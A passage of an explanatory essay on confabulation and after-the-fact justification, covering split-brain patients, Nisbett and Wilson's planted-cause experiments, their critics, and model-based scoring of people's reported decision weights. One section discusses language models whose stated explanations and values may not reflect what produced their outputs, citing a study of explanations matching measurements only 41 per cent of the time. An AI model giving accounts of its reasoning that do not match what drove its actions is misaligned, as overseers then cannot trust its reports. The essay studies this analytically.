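# Confabulated reasons and after-the-fact moral justification: how far people's stated values explain what they do

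## Endorsing a value and explaining a choice

People often explain their choices and moral verdicts, and listeners mostly believe them. Since the 1970s, psychologists have gathered evidence that some of these explanations are sincere but wrong about what produced the choice. Philosophers disagree about how far this weakens people's apparent authority over their own values. The same doubt now arises about AI systems, which can state values on request, and it raises the question of whether people know what produces their choices any better than these systems do.

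A case from neurology gives a clear example of a confabulated reason. In the late 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient whose surgeons had cut his corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, to relieve his epilepsy. After this operation, the right hemisphere sees only the left of the visual field, and the left hemisphere sees only the right. The right hemisphere controls the left hand and in most patients cannot speak, while the left hemisphere controls the right hand and produces speech. The researchers showed a snow scene to the patient's right hemisphere and a bird's foot to his left, and asked him to point to a matching picture with each hand. His left hand pointed to a shovel, which matched the snow, and his right hand to a chicken, which matched the foot. When they asked why his left hand was pointing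 to the shovel, he answered at once that it was for cleaning out a chicken shed, as Gazzaniga recounts in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998).

The half of the brain that produced this answer had received no information about the snow. Instead of saying that he did not know, the patient made up a reason from what he could see, and he believed it. Gazzaniga and LeDoux named this capacity "the interpreter". *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes another test, with a patient known as P.S. who could read with both hemispheres. When the written command "stand up" went to his right hemisphere, he stood, and explained aloud that he had needed to stretch.

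These split-brain cases are unusually clear because the experimenters supplied the real cause of the behavior and knew that the speaking hemisphere had no access to it. Nobody can arrange this in a person with an intact brain, so applying the findings to other people requires separate evidence.

### How the word left the clinic

Neurologists call such answers confabulation. In his *Introduction* to a collection of papers on the subject, the philosopher William Hirstein traces the term to the German neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke. In the early 1900s they applied it to amnesic patients who, when asked about the previous day, reported events that had happened long ago or not at all. A systematic review, *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, instead credits the word to Korsakoff, after whom the amnesia is now named. It adds that in 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished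 spontaneous confabulation, which has a dream-like content, from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that fills a gap in memory.

Gap-filling is also common outside amnesia. Hirstein writes that over the twentieth century, clinicians extended the word "confabulation" to paralysed patients who blamed arthritis for not moving an arm, blind patients who insisted that they could see, and split-brain patients. Researchers then found something similar in people under hypnosis, who carried out a suggestion but gave another reason for doing so. Psychologists who study ordinary choice took up the idea after Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that people said they had chosen stockings for their quality, when position on the table had influenced the choice.

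Clinicians originally defined confabulation as a false report about a memory, but falsity is a poor test, because an amnesic patient who guesses the day of the week may happen to be right. Hirstein proposes six conditions: the speaker makes a claim, believes it, is confident of it, bases it on an ill-grounded thought, does not know that the thought is ill-grounded, and should know. The last condition makes sense for patients, since Hirstein holds that damage to the brain's checking processes lets their bad answers through. It fits healthy people less well, because their checking processes may work perfectly and still have no access to the causes of their choices. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, therefore requires only that people in everyday cases are ignorant of key causes of their choice and make an ill-grounded claim about those causes without realising it.

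In healthy people, confabulation means sincerely giving a poorly grounded explanation of one's own choice or behaviour without realising that it is poorly grounded. The explanation may still be true by luck. A person who knows the explanation is false is lying rather than confabulating.

### Reasons that move people and reasons that support a choice

Bortolotti gives an everyday example that illustrates the remaining definitions. A company director hires Tim over Arya. She says Tim had more relevant experience and presented himself more confidently. In fact, Arya matched him on both counts, and an unconscious bias tipped the director's decision. Suppose she also says, with feeling, that she believes in hiring on merit.

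That last statement is an endorsement. To endorse a value or desire is to stand behind it as one's own, usually by affirming it and giving reasons for it. The philosopher Richard Moran made this idea central to the theory of self-knowledge. *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019) summarises his view that people who can give reasons for a belief or choice know it in a special first-personal way, through the reasons they have for making it theirs. The director knows she believes in merit because she has thought about whether it ought to count and concluded that it should, not because she has watched herself hire people.

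A justifying reason is a consideration that supports a choice, whether or not it motivated anyone. Philosophers more often call this a "normative reason". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), most of them take such reasons to be facts, since only what is true can count in favour of doing something. By that standard the director has offered no justifying reason, because Tim does not have more experience than Arya. If he did, his experience would support hiring him even if the director had never thought of it.

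A motivating reason is the consideration that actually moved someone to choose or judge as they did. Suppose the director chose Tim because he is a friend's son and she wanted to please the friend. That would be her motivating reason, but it would do nothing to justify the appointment. In Bortolotti's version, a hidden bias influenced the director, but it was not a consideration she acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recognises a separate class for such causes, which explain an action without favouring it or having motivated the agent. So the director can be wrong to cite experience either because friendship moved her or because what influenced her decision was not a consideration of hers at all.

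Post hoc justification, also called rationalization, means producing reasons to support a verdict after reaching it. The director would be doing this if she settled on Tim in the first minute of his interview and then searched his CV for points in his favour. If she knows that she decided early and is now preparing a case for the board, she is not confabulating. She confabulates only if she sincerely reports that she chose him because of his CV.

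The question "Why did you hire Tim?" is ambiguous for this reason, and the ambiguity matters to anyone who scores the answers. Bortolotti points out that the sentence "Tim has more experience" could come from a director in several positions:

- She believed it, wrongly, and hired him because of it. Her explanation is then correct and her belief about the candidates is false.
- The bias moved her, and she offers his experience as the explanation. This is confabulation.
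- She heard a request to defend the choice, and offers his experience as a defence without claiming that it moved her. The defence is poor, since the CVs do not bear it out, but she has not misreported a cause.

An experimenter who treats every such answer as an attempt at explanation will count too many confabulations. Bortolotti accepts that some answers in the classic studies may be of the other kinds, but she thinks confabulation is the most plausible reading of most of them. She adds that people who decide rationally should be moved, at least in part, by reasons they consider good, so a defence unconnected to the decision is also a failing.

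### Three failures that are easy to confuse

Writers on self-knowledge often cite the same handful of experiments, which test different things, as proof that people do not know their own minds.

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett describe a girl, Anna, who picks chocolate ice cream because her sister did, but says she picked it because chocolate is her favourite. Anna knows what she chose but is wrong about why. Psychologists test for this kind of error by introducing an influence that participants are unlikely to notice and then asking them for their reasons. They can also fit a statistical model to a person's choices and compare the weight each factor has in the model with the weight the person reports giving it.

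*Being wrong about the choice.* Anna now asks for chocolate, but her mother mishears and asks why she chose vanilla. Anna replies that vanilla has the more delicate flavour. Her answer raises doubt about whether she knows what she chose, and insight into the causes of her choice would not settle it. Experimenters test for this by secretly swapping a person's choice for the rejected option. Failure to notice the swap is called choice blindness. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett argue that in some of these studies, participants are right about what they prefer by the time they defend it, but haven't noticed that their preference changed. If so, they are wrong only about their earlier choice.

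*Finding reasons only after the verdict.* A director who makes up her mind in the first minute may be right about what she chose and why it was a good choice. If she is at fault, it is because the reasons she gives the board played no part in her decision. Reasons found afterward can still be good, just as mathematicians often guess a theorem before they can prove it and the proof is no worse for that. But they cannot be evidence of how she reached her decision. To test whether moral judgments also come before the reasons given for them, researchers interview people about taboo acts in stories that rule out the usual harms, and see whether people keep their verdict when their reasons don't hold up. Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model predicts that they often will, because it holds that quick intuitions usually produce the verdict and reasoning follows. Other experiments test whether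 the moral principles people cite affect their judgments and conduct.

Evidence for one of these failures is not evidence for the others. Bortolotti makes this point about hidden causes. People who cannot say what swayed them still report their choice sincerely and endorse it, and she thinks it is too demanding to require that people know the mechanism behind an attitude in order to know the attitude itself. Researchers discovered many of those mechanisms only by studying groups systematically.

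### What produced the act, and what the value does next

When someone professes a value to explain an act, we can ask whether the value produced that act and whether, once professed, it shapes what the person does later, and the two answers can differ.

The director's claim that experience decided Tim's appointment is false. But she has now made it in front of the board, and when the next vacancy comes up she counts each candidate's years of relevant work before she meets any of them. Her claim doesn't explain why Tim was appointed, but it does commit her to a standard that she then follows. Conversely, a director who was swayed by experience on one occasion may never give it weight again.

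There is some evidence that reasons people give after a choice can have this forward effect. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett cite a choice-blindness study in which participants saw pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. Those who had unknowingly defended the face they had rejected chose that face when they saw the same pair again. Their reasons could not have produced the original choice, which was for the other face, but their later choices followed what they had defended.

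Research on couples points the other way. Wilson and colleagues asked people to assess their relationship with the person they were dating and predict how it would go. Participants who had to list reasons for their assessment made less accurate predictions than those who did not. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett suggest that the results differ because people already have attitudes about a partner but none about a stranger's face, so giving reasons may fix a preference only where there was none before. This is a conjecture from two very dissimilar studies. If it is right, giving reasons would commit people least on the matters they already care about, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that stating a moral value helps people adopt it.

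This distinction makes it harder to dismiss what someone professes. Professed values or reasons are idle commentary only if they make no difference to what the speaker does. Showing that a value did not produce one past act doesn't establish this, because the value may still guide later acts.

### The worry about AI and the parity argument

Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, learn from large amounts of human text, and developers then train them further to give answers that people approve of. Such a system can produce fluent endorsements of honesty or fairness and arguments for either. The worry is that training may have shaped what the system outputs when asked about its values without making those values affect what it does in other tasks.

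The closest evidence concerns explanations, which are easier to check than values. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model try to make computer programs run faster by adjusting how a compiler translates them, and explain why each change should work. The changes improved performance 72 per cent of the time, but the explanations matched the measurements only 41 per cent of the time. When the task was to tune the training of a neural network, where the relevant quantities are directly visible, 60 per cent of the changes helped and 90 per cent of the explanations matched. The explanations read equally well throughout. Chacón Sartori suggests that such output may be structurally analogous to human confabulation.

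That comparison needs care. The work covers only two technical tasks, and the scoring checks whether the model's claim about the computer was correct, not whether it names what led the model to pick that change. A model might choose a setting because of a mistaken hypothesis about memory use and then report that hypothesis. Its report would be scored as a miss, even though it would be a faithful explanation, meaning one that names the factors that actually produced the output. Similarly, the director who hired Tim because she wrongly believed he had more experience would be explaining her choice faithfully if she cited that belief.

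According to the parity argument, if confabulation discredits an AI's endorsements, it discredits human endorsements too.

1. AI systems often state reasons and values that do not identify what produced their outputs. (Empirical.)
2. People often state reasons and values that do not identify what produced their choices and verdicts. (Empirical.)
3. If confabulation discredits an AI's endorsements, it does so because of this mismatch between account and cause, and a mismatch of the same kind and extent counts equally against any speaker. (Philosophical.)
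4. The human mismatch is of the same kind and extent, and nothing else about people makes up for it, such as a stronger influence of their professed values on later conduct. (Largely empirical, though it takes philosophy to say what would make up for it.)
5. Therefore, if confabulation discredits an AI's endorsements, it discredits human endorsements too.

The claim about AI systems in premise 1 prompts the argument, but the conclusion follows from the other three premises alone. Because the conclusion is conditional, people can also use it to argue in opposite directions. Someone convinced that confabulation makes an AI's professed values worthless would have to say the same about people's values, while anyone certain that human endorsements still count despite the experiments would need an objection to the AI other than confabulation.

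## Experiments that plant a hidden cause and ask for reasons

The parity argument depends on the claim that the reasons people give often fail to identify what produced their choices. To test this, an experimenter has to know what produced a choice, and the simplest way to know is to plant the cause. The experimenter assigns people at random to two groups, changes one feature of the situation for one group, and compares what the groups do. A reliable difference must come from that feature. The experimenter then asks people what influenced them and notes whether they mention the feature.

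Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, applied this approach to everyday judgments and reviewed earlier experiments that bear on the same question. They drew three conclusions:

1. People often cannot say accurately how a particular stimulus (anything in the situation that might affect them) influenced a judgment, choice or other response that involves inference. Sometimes they do not notice the stimulus, or their own response, or the fact that they drew an inference at all.
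2. When people explain a response, they may not consult a memory of how it came about. They may instead apply a theory about what usually causes responses of that kind.
3. Their explanations are sometimes correct, but only because the theory happens to fit the case.

We would therefore expect people to report a cause accurately when it is easy to notice and seems a plausible explanation for what they did, and to make mistakes when the real cause is easy to overlook or sounds absurd.

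### Causes that people missed

In the best-known study, experimenters posing as consumer researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People favoured pairs further to the right, preferring the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried look at the interviewer. A larger study, in which 378 people judged four different nightgowns, found the same preference for items on the right. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the position effect while trying, without success, to manipulate the smell of the garments.

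In another study, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 male psychology students memorise a list of word pairs and then answer questions such as "name a detergent". They expected students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" to be more likely to answer "Tide". All eight planted pairs made the target answer more common, raising its frequency on average from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but when asked why they had given each answer, they almost never mentioned a word pair. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

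When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the words had probably had an effect. To find out whether those students had detected anything, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word:

awareness ratio = students who reported an influence ÷ students whom the cue influenced

Nobody can observe the lower figure directly, so Nisbett and Wilson estimated it by subtracting the number of students who gave the target answer without the cue from the number who gave it after learning the cue.

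Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 students learn "ocean–moon" and 40 do not, and that 8 students in the first group and 4 in the second answer "Tide". Since 4 students gave that answer without the cue, about 4 of the 8 in the first group would probably have given it anyway, so the cue influenced about 4 people. If 2 students say that it influenced them, the ratio of reported to estimated influence is 2 ÷ 4, or 50 per cent. If all 8 say so, it is 200 per cent.

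In the actual study the ratio ranged from 0 to 244 per cent. A ratio of 0 means that nobody reported an influence, although the cue had swayed some people, and 244 per cent means that nearly two and a half people reported an influence for every one the cue had probably swayed. If students could detect the cue's effect on them, the ratios should have stayed near 100 per cent. Even a ratio of 100 per cent would not prove that they could, because the 4 students who reported an influence might be the 4 who would have said "Tide" regardless. The measure is also unstable in small groups, because it divides by the difference between two small counts. In the invented example, one more "Tide" in the uncued group would raise the ratio for 8 reports from 200 to 267 per cent.

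In a third study, some people got cause and effect backwards. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. Half saw him answer warmly and enthusiastically, and half saw him play a rigid man who distrusted his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both recordings, but most of those who saw the warm version found these traits attractive, and most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Both groups denied that how much they liked him overall had influenced these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said instead that the traits had made them like him less. But the traits cannot explain why one group liked him and the other did not, because they barely differed between the recordings.

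An earlier experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter shows how people explain their actions when they miss the real cause. Participants took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Beforehand, the experimenters gave some of them a dummy pill and said it would cause palpitations, trembling and a fluttering stomach. The experimenters expected this group to blame the pill for their symptoms and so tolerate stronger shocks. The group tolerated four times as much current as the others. Afterwards, only 3 of the 12 interviewed said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. In a typical answer, one participant supposed he had got used to shocks by building radios as a boy. When the experimenter explained the hypothesis, participants tended to find it interesting and probably true of many people, but not of themselves.

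### Causes that people supplied

The same design can also reveal the opposite error, in which people credit something that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the whole scene, and others read versions that left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. The cuts made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, with averages less than a tenth of a point apart on a seven-point scale. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact. In another study, a promise that electric shocks would do "no permanent damage" did not affect how much shock students expected to accept, but most of those who read it said it had.

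Both errors appear in an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The room contained poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords. After finding the easier solutions, most people could not find the last one, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds.

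Fewer than a third of the participants said the swinging cord had helped them, even after persistent questioning. Some said the idea had just dawned on them. A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. For some participants, Maier had first twirled a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of these participants said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even the participants who correctly named the real hint may have been guessing, since those who were also given the useless hint credited that instead.

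Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, point out that in the same experiment, every participant who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint, while those who described a single step did not remember it. So some participants may have failed to report the hint because they couldn't remember it. Those who reached the solution all at once may have attended to the swinging cord too briefly to recall it, and then cited the decoy instead.

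### Theories about what causes what

Nisbett and Wilson think that most explanations come from a shared stock of beliefs about why people do things. Some of these are explicit rules, such as stopping because the light changed. Others are assumptions absorbed from the culture, such as that an athlete praises an aftershave because its maker pays him to. People can also rely on patterns they think they have seen in their own behavior. When they have no existing belief to draw on, they can link a cause to an effect because the two seem alike.

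On this view, a person who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there has asked herself why people in general enjoy parties, found a plausible answer, and checked only that no one she strongly disliked was there. An outsider who didn't know who was at the party couldn't make that check, but could otherwise have given the same explanation. The bystander experiments of Bibb Latané and John Darley fit this account. People were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present, but participants denied that the others had influenced them, and outsiders who only read a description also predicted no influence. Researchers later made comparing participants' explanations with outsiders' a method in its own right.

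The theory explains why confabulated reasons sound sensible, and it allows that people sometimes give true ones. If a stranger hits someone and walks away, the victim will dislike him and will correctly say why, because the blow is hard to miss and is an obvious reason for dislike. The position of a pair of stockings is just as easy to see, but people do not expect it to affect quality.

Nisbett and Wilson say they picked the situations in these studies largely because they expected participants to be wrong. They add that the attempt mostly failed, because most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect and many that they expected not to matter did. In general, their predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. This is some evidence against rigging, and it fits their theory, since two psychologists relying on common beliefs about causes did no better than anyone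 else. But they were still looking for errors rather than sampling everyday choices, which limits how much the studies can show.

They also admit weaknesses in particular studies. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Students asked about the crib passage may have taken the question as a hint that the passage mattered. Adair and Spinner's *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) makes this last objection, arguing that the data do not hold up when analyzed for "demand characteristics", the cues in an experiment that suggest which answer the experimenter wants.

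One of Nisbett and Wilson's studies suggests that such cues do not fully explain the answers people give. They showed a documentary to 90 students. Some watched it with a power saw running outside, others with the projector out of focus, and a control group with no distraction. Neither disturbance affected the students' ratings of the film. The experimenter apologised for the bad conditions and asked whether they had influenced the ratings. In the noise group, 55 per cent said that the noise had lowered at least one rating, but only 27 per cent of the poor-focus group said this of the focus. A simple wish to agree with the experimenter would not explain the difference. People may think noise is more likely than poor focus to spoil a film.

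### Do people lack access to the causes of their choices?

In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller attacked both Nisbett and Wilson's theory and their statistics. They objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position so that nothing could refute it. Under the third conclusion, for example, a wrong report counts as evidence that people lack access to their mental processes, and a right report as a lucky application of a theory.

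Nisbett and Wilson proposed a test that could count against their view. They would treat a report as a sign of awareness if it was more accurate than the guess of an outsider who had a general description of the situation. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had already run such a test, using judgments of a job applicant, and found that participants were no more accurate than outsiders. Smith and Miller argue that several of the studies by Nisbett and his associates used inappropriate statistical tests, and that a reanalysis of the job applicant study gives clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. Adair and Spinner call the comparison with outsiders confounded. Agreement between a participant and an outsider does not show that both are guessing, because the participant may remember what influenced her, and it may be the same thing an outsider would guess.

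Smith and Miller also object that Nisbett and Wilson define causality in a way that denies participants access to it. In most of these studies the cause is a difference between two groups, and each participant belongs to only one of them. A student who read the whole *Rabbit, Run* scene had no experience of reading it without the crib. Nihm (1984) makes the same point in *Self-reports on mental processes*, a short note that reads as satire. Nihm proposes to prove that people lack self-insight by showing each person one condition, asking what the experimenter varied, and concluding from the wrong answers that people do not understand their own behaviour.

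The objection is a sound criticism of the questions, but the same problem affects ordinary explanations. A shopper who says she chose a pair for its knit implies that she might have chosen differently without it, and she has never experienced that alternative either. If people cannot know such things from a single experience, they have the same difficulty whenever they give a reason for what they did, and Nisbett and Wilson's second conclusion describes how they cope.

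Smith and Miller also doubt the motive for the theory. The hypothesis in the pill experiment and others like it was that people had reasoned about the source of their symptoms, but participants reported no such reasoning. One could infer that it never happened, but Nisbett and Wilson protect the hypothesis from this evidence by holding that people cannot report the reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson answer that the result holds whatever process produced it, because something about the pill instructions made people accept more current, and their explanations left out the pill. That is enough to support the claim that people miss causes of their behavior, but it does not support the particular hidden reasoning that the experimenters proposed.

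In a 1980 paper that he called a refutation, Peter White hypothesised that people report causes more accurately when they remember the events involved. If he were right, poor memory would explain many of the errors, and better memory would correct them. Sprangers, van den Brink and colleagues (1987), in *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson*, reanalysed his data and found no evidence for the hypothesis. They also questioned his design and ran a revised version of the experiment with 51 undergraduates. The failure to find an effect of memory in White's data does not prove that memory never helps.

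### Reports made during a task

In Ericsson and Simon's model, people can report what they are currently attending to, which is held in short-term memory. They can do this while solving a problem if asked to think aloud. Soon after their attention shifts, the information becomes harder to recover. If they are asked about something they never attended to, they have no memory of it and must infer an answer.

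The model predicts that reports during a task should be accurate and that reports afterwards should deteriorate in predictable ways. The evidence for the first prediction is strong in one kind of task, sorting. In an experiment by Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell, people sorted cards and stated the rule they were following. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would. In another sorting study, people gave reasons consistent with their placements on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. When people thought aloud while solving block puzzles, their words also revealed the steps that led to solutions that seemed sudden to them.

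Ericsson and Simon argue that the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed used procedures that should not be expected to produce accurate reports. Some questions invited speculation. If an experimenter tells you that you took more shock than average and asks why you suppose you did, it is far from clear that you should search your memory. Other questions required information that memory could not contain, such as how subjects compared with another group or would have reacted in different circumstances. Ericsson and Simon also think most of the questions came too late. Nisbett and Wilson say they usually asked immediately, often within seconds. Both claims can be true, because on Ericsson and Simon's model a few seconds and a change of focus are enough to clear short-term memory.

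The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own sensations, emotions, plans and focus of attention better than outsiders do, and can often describe intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon reply that, under their model, these are exactly the things people can report. They criticise Nisbett and Wilson for never defining the line between such "content" and the "process" behind it, and Smith and Miller make the same criticism. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their studies do not rule out accurate reports, for instance if someone interrupted people in the middle of a process or coached them to watch for it.

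Researchers still disagree about which kinds of thinking people can accurately report by thinking aloud. A person sorting cards by a rule deliberately holds the rule in mind, but liking a teacher, or judging one pair of stockings better than another, may involve nothing comparable. Ericsson and Simon say they could only speculate about most of the processes Nisbett and Wilson discuss, because no one had measured what people attend to during them. People also usually explain their choices afterward, when someone asks why, and Ericsson and Simon also expect a good deal of inference in those explanations.

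### Was position really the cause?

Ben Newell and David Shanks reexamined the stockings study in a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences. They argue that a test of awareness has to ask about the information that drove the decision, and position may not have driven it directly. Shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair if it was as good as the last. Because the stockings were identical, this rule would lead to the pair on the far right. The shopper's reason would then be a comparison between pairs, which she might have been able to report, and she would be right to deny that she chose a pair for its position. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a similar explanation, that shoppers habitually hold off on choosing the first items they see.

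If shoppers used this rule, it is odd that they did not say so. A commentary on the review proposes that they had nothing to report. No pair was better than another, so any difference in quality they cited was bound to be imaginary. Judging people's insight from such a case would be like judging their colour vision in the dark. This is a serious objection to treating the stockings as typical. It applies less to the nightgowns, which did differ and still showed the effect of position, and to the teacher, whose manner gave students an excellent reason to dislike him.

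Other commentators thought that Newell and Shanks had made conscious reasons look too powerful. Shanks and Newell answer several of these criticisms in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*. Ogilvie and Carruthers warned that people can give informative reports after a decision without having had that knowledge, or used it, when they decided. Shanks and Newell accept the general point and agree that it is hard to show that the reported knowledge caused the decision. They suggest checking whether people's choices follow their reports more closely than they follow their feelings. Sher and Winkielman argued that having a mental state is different from being aware of it. Shanks and Newell grant that people could have one without the other, but they think that in practice the connection is much tighter than most psychologists assume.

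Ingram and Prochownik accused Shanks and Newell of confusing awareness of a stimulus with awareness of its influence. Shanks and Newell deny this and distinguish remote causes from immediate ones. For example, someone may eat spinach because she believes it is healthy, having forgotten that her mother told her so. Her belief is the immediate cause, and she can report it. They consider the forgotten lesson irrelevant to understanding her decision.

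On this account, the shopper's real reason would be her belief that one pair was the best, and position would be a remote cause of that belief. But this leaves open why she thought that pair was the best, and the quality she cited was one the other three pairs also had. Shanks and Newell also hold that one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. By that standard, position was also a cause whenever a shopper would have picked a different pair had the order changed. The comparison account makes the shopper's thinking more reasonable than Nisbett and Wilson suggest, but it does not make what she said about the stockings true.

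*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, defends introspection by narrowing what it is supposed to reveal. It argues that the proper target of introspection is a mental process itself, and that sceptics have wrongly treated the psychological causes of the process as the target and mistaken reasoning and retrospection for introspection. On this view, a shopper might be fully aware of comparing one pair with another while knowing nothing about what influenced her choice, and her later remarks about the knit would be reasoning about that choice rather than failed introspection.

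If the distinction holds, the stockings study is poor evidence against introspection, but it is still evidence about the reasons people give. When people ask a friend why she took a job, or a juror why he voted to convict, they want to know what made the difference, and they assume the answer is more than a guess. The article's defense of people's awareness of deciding depends on conceding that they may have no special insight into the causes.

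### From missed causes to false reasons

A person can miss one cause of a response and still give a true reason for it. Some students answered "Tide" after learning the word pair "ocean–moon". On the average figures, about half of them would have given the target answer without the cue, so for those students "my mother uses it" may have been the whole reason. For the others, the cue may have worked only because they already knew the brand from home. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the planted factors may often have been necessary for a response but not sufficient, and that participants may often have been right to think something else more important. Comparing groups shows that a factor influenced some people, but not which ones. The stocking experiment is stronger evidence of false reasons, because the differences in quality that participants cited did not exist. Choice-blindness experiments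 later gained a similar advantage by swapping the item a person had chosen.

The error rate in these studies also cannot be used to estimate the rate in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson's participants were almost never accurate about the planted factor, but the researchers had looked for situations where people would be wrong. Their theory predicts many correct answers where causes are obvious and fit common beliefs, and they did not try to count how often that happens.

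A donor who says "I gave the money because I care about the poor" is naming a very plausible cause. If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people explain their actions by citing plausible causes, she would readily give that reason whether compassion or a friend's presence moved her. How readily she gives it is therefore no evidence that it is true, and the planted-cause experiments don't estimate how often such reasons are true. To estimate that, researchers need to know how much each consideration influenced a particular person's choices.

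## Experiments that score self-reports against a model of the choice

To find out how often people are right about their reasons, researchers need choices that were not selected to expose errors, and a measure of what influenced each person's choice that does not depend on what the person says.

Repeated choices can supply that measure. If a woman picks a large flat with a long commute over a small one near her office, she may have chosen it for its size or for its kitchen. If she makes a hundred such choices, and size, commute and kitchen vary independently, a statistical model can estimate how much each feature counts for her. Researchers can then compare these estimates, called weights, with the weights she reports. The resulting score reflects what she gets right as well as what she gets wrong, though only for choices of that kind.

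### The job applicant study

Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows took a step in this direction in 1977 by scoring reports about several influences at once. As Nisbett and Wilson describe the experiment, women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The experimenters independently varied five things: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Participants judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how these factors had influenced each judgment. Observers, who saw no file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was physically attractive would affect how much they liked her.

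The experimenters compared each factor's average reported influence with its actual effect, which was the difference in ratings between participants whose file included the factor and those whose file did not. They measured the match by correlation, which is 1 when two lists of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. For intelligence, the correlation with the actual effects was 0.94 for participants' reports and 0.98 for observers' guesses. For the other judgments, participants' reports were very inaccurate, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and observers' guesses were about as inaccurate. The two groups' answers were very similar, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same theories about what influences such judgments, and that these theories are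 sound for intelligence because the culture has clear rules about what should count as a sign of it.

Each of these correlations compares group averages, so none of them shows what any one participant knew. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant more, because she seems human, and the other half like her less, and everyone reports their own reaction correctly. The average effect and the average report are then both zero. Observers who guess that coffee makes no difference will match the participants as a group, although each participant knew how the coffee had affected them and the observers did not. Averaging can also make a sample look more accurate than its members are, because individual errors tend to cancel, as Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) point out in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*. But averaging does not explain the three poor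 results. If participants had reported their own reactions accurately, the average report would have matched the average effect, apart from chance differences between the groups.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, also object that Nisbett and Wilson's work and other research of the 1970s and 1980s assumed everyone weighs all the attributes of an option and adds up the results. Someone who always takes the largest flat chooses by size alone. A model built on that assumption may misdescribe her choices, so that her accurate report is counted as an error.

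### A hundred choices and nine attributes

To avoid both problems, Morris and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person and let the method of choosing vary. They recruited American adults online to match the national population in age, race and gender. Each participant made 100 choices between two options, using a table that listed nine attributes of each. In two of the studies, the options were hypothetical homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they were real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not warn them that questions about it would follow.

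Afterwards participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also said whether they had used each of three common shortcuts:

- choosing by a single attribute and ignoring the rest;
- giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about;
- noting only which option was better on an attribute, and not by how much.

Some of these shortcuts can be combined, so there are six possible methods, including the full weighing of everything. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices and calculated how probable each was, penalising methods flexible enough to fit almost any pattern. Only 40 per cent of participants turned out to use full weighing. To check the procedure, the researchers ran it on simulated choosers with known weights and methods. It identified the right shortcuts for more than 80 per cent of them and recovered the weights almost perfectly.

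An invented renter who considers four attributes shows how the scoring works. Under full weighing, the model calculates the value of a home as

value = sum over all attributes of (weight × the home's score on that attribute)

and expects her to pick the home with the higher value most of the time.

| Attribute | Fitted weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Short commute | 0.6 | 0.2 |
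| Good kitchen | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Quiet street | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Suppose she sees two homes of the same size that are equally quiet. One scores 1 for commute and 0 for kitchen, and the other scores the reverse. Her reported weights make the home with the good kitchen worth 0.4 more. If she keeps picking homes with the short commute, the model gives commute more weight than kitchen, as in the table.

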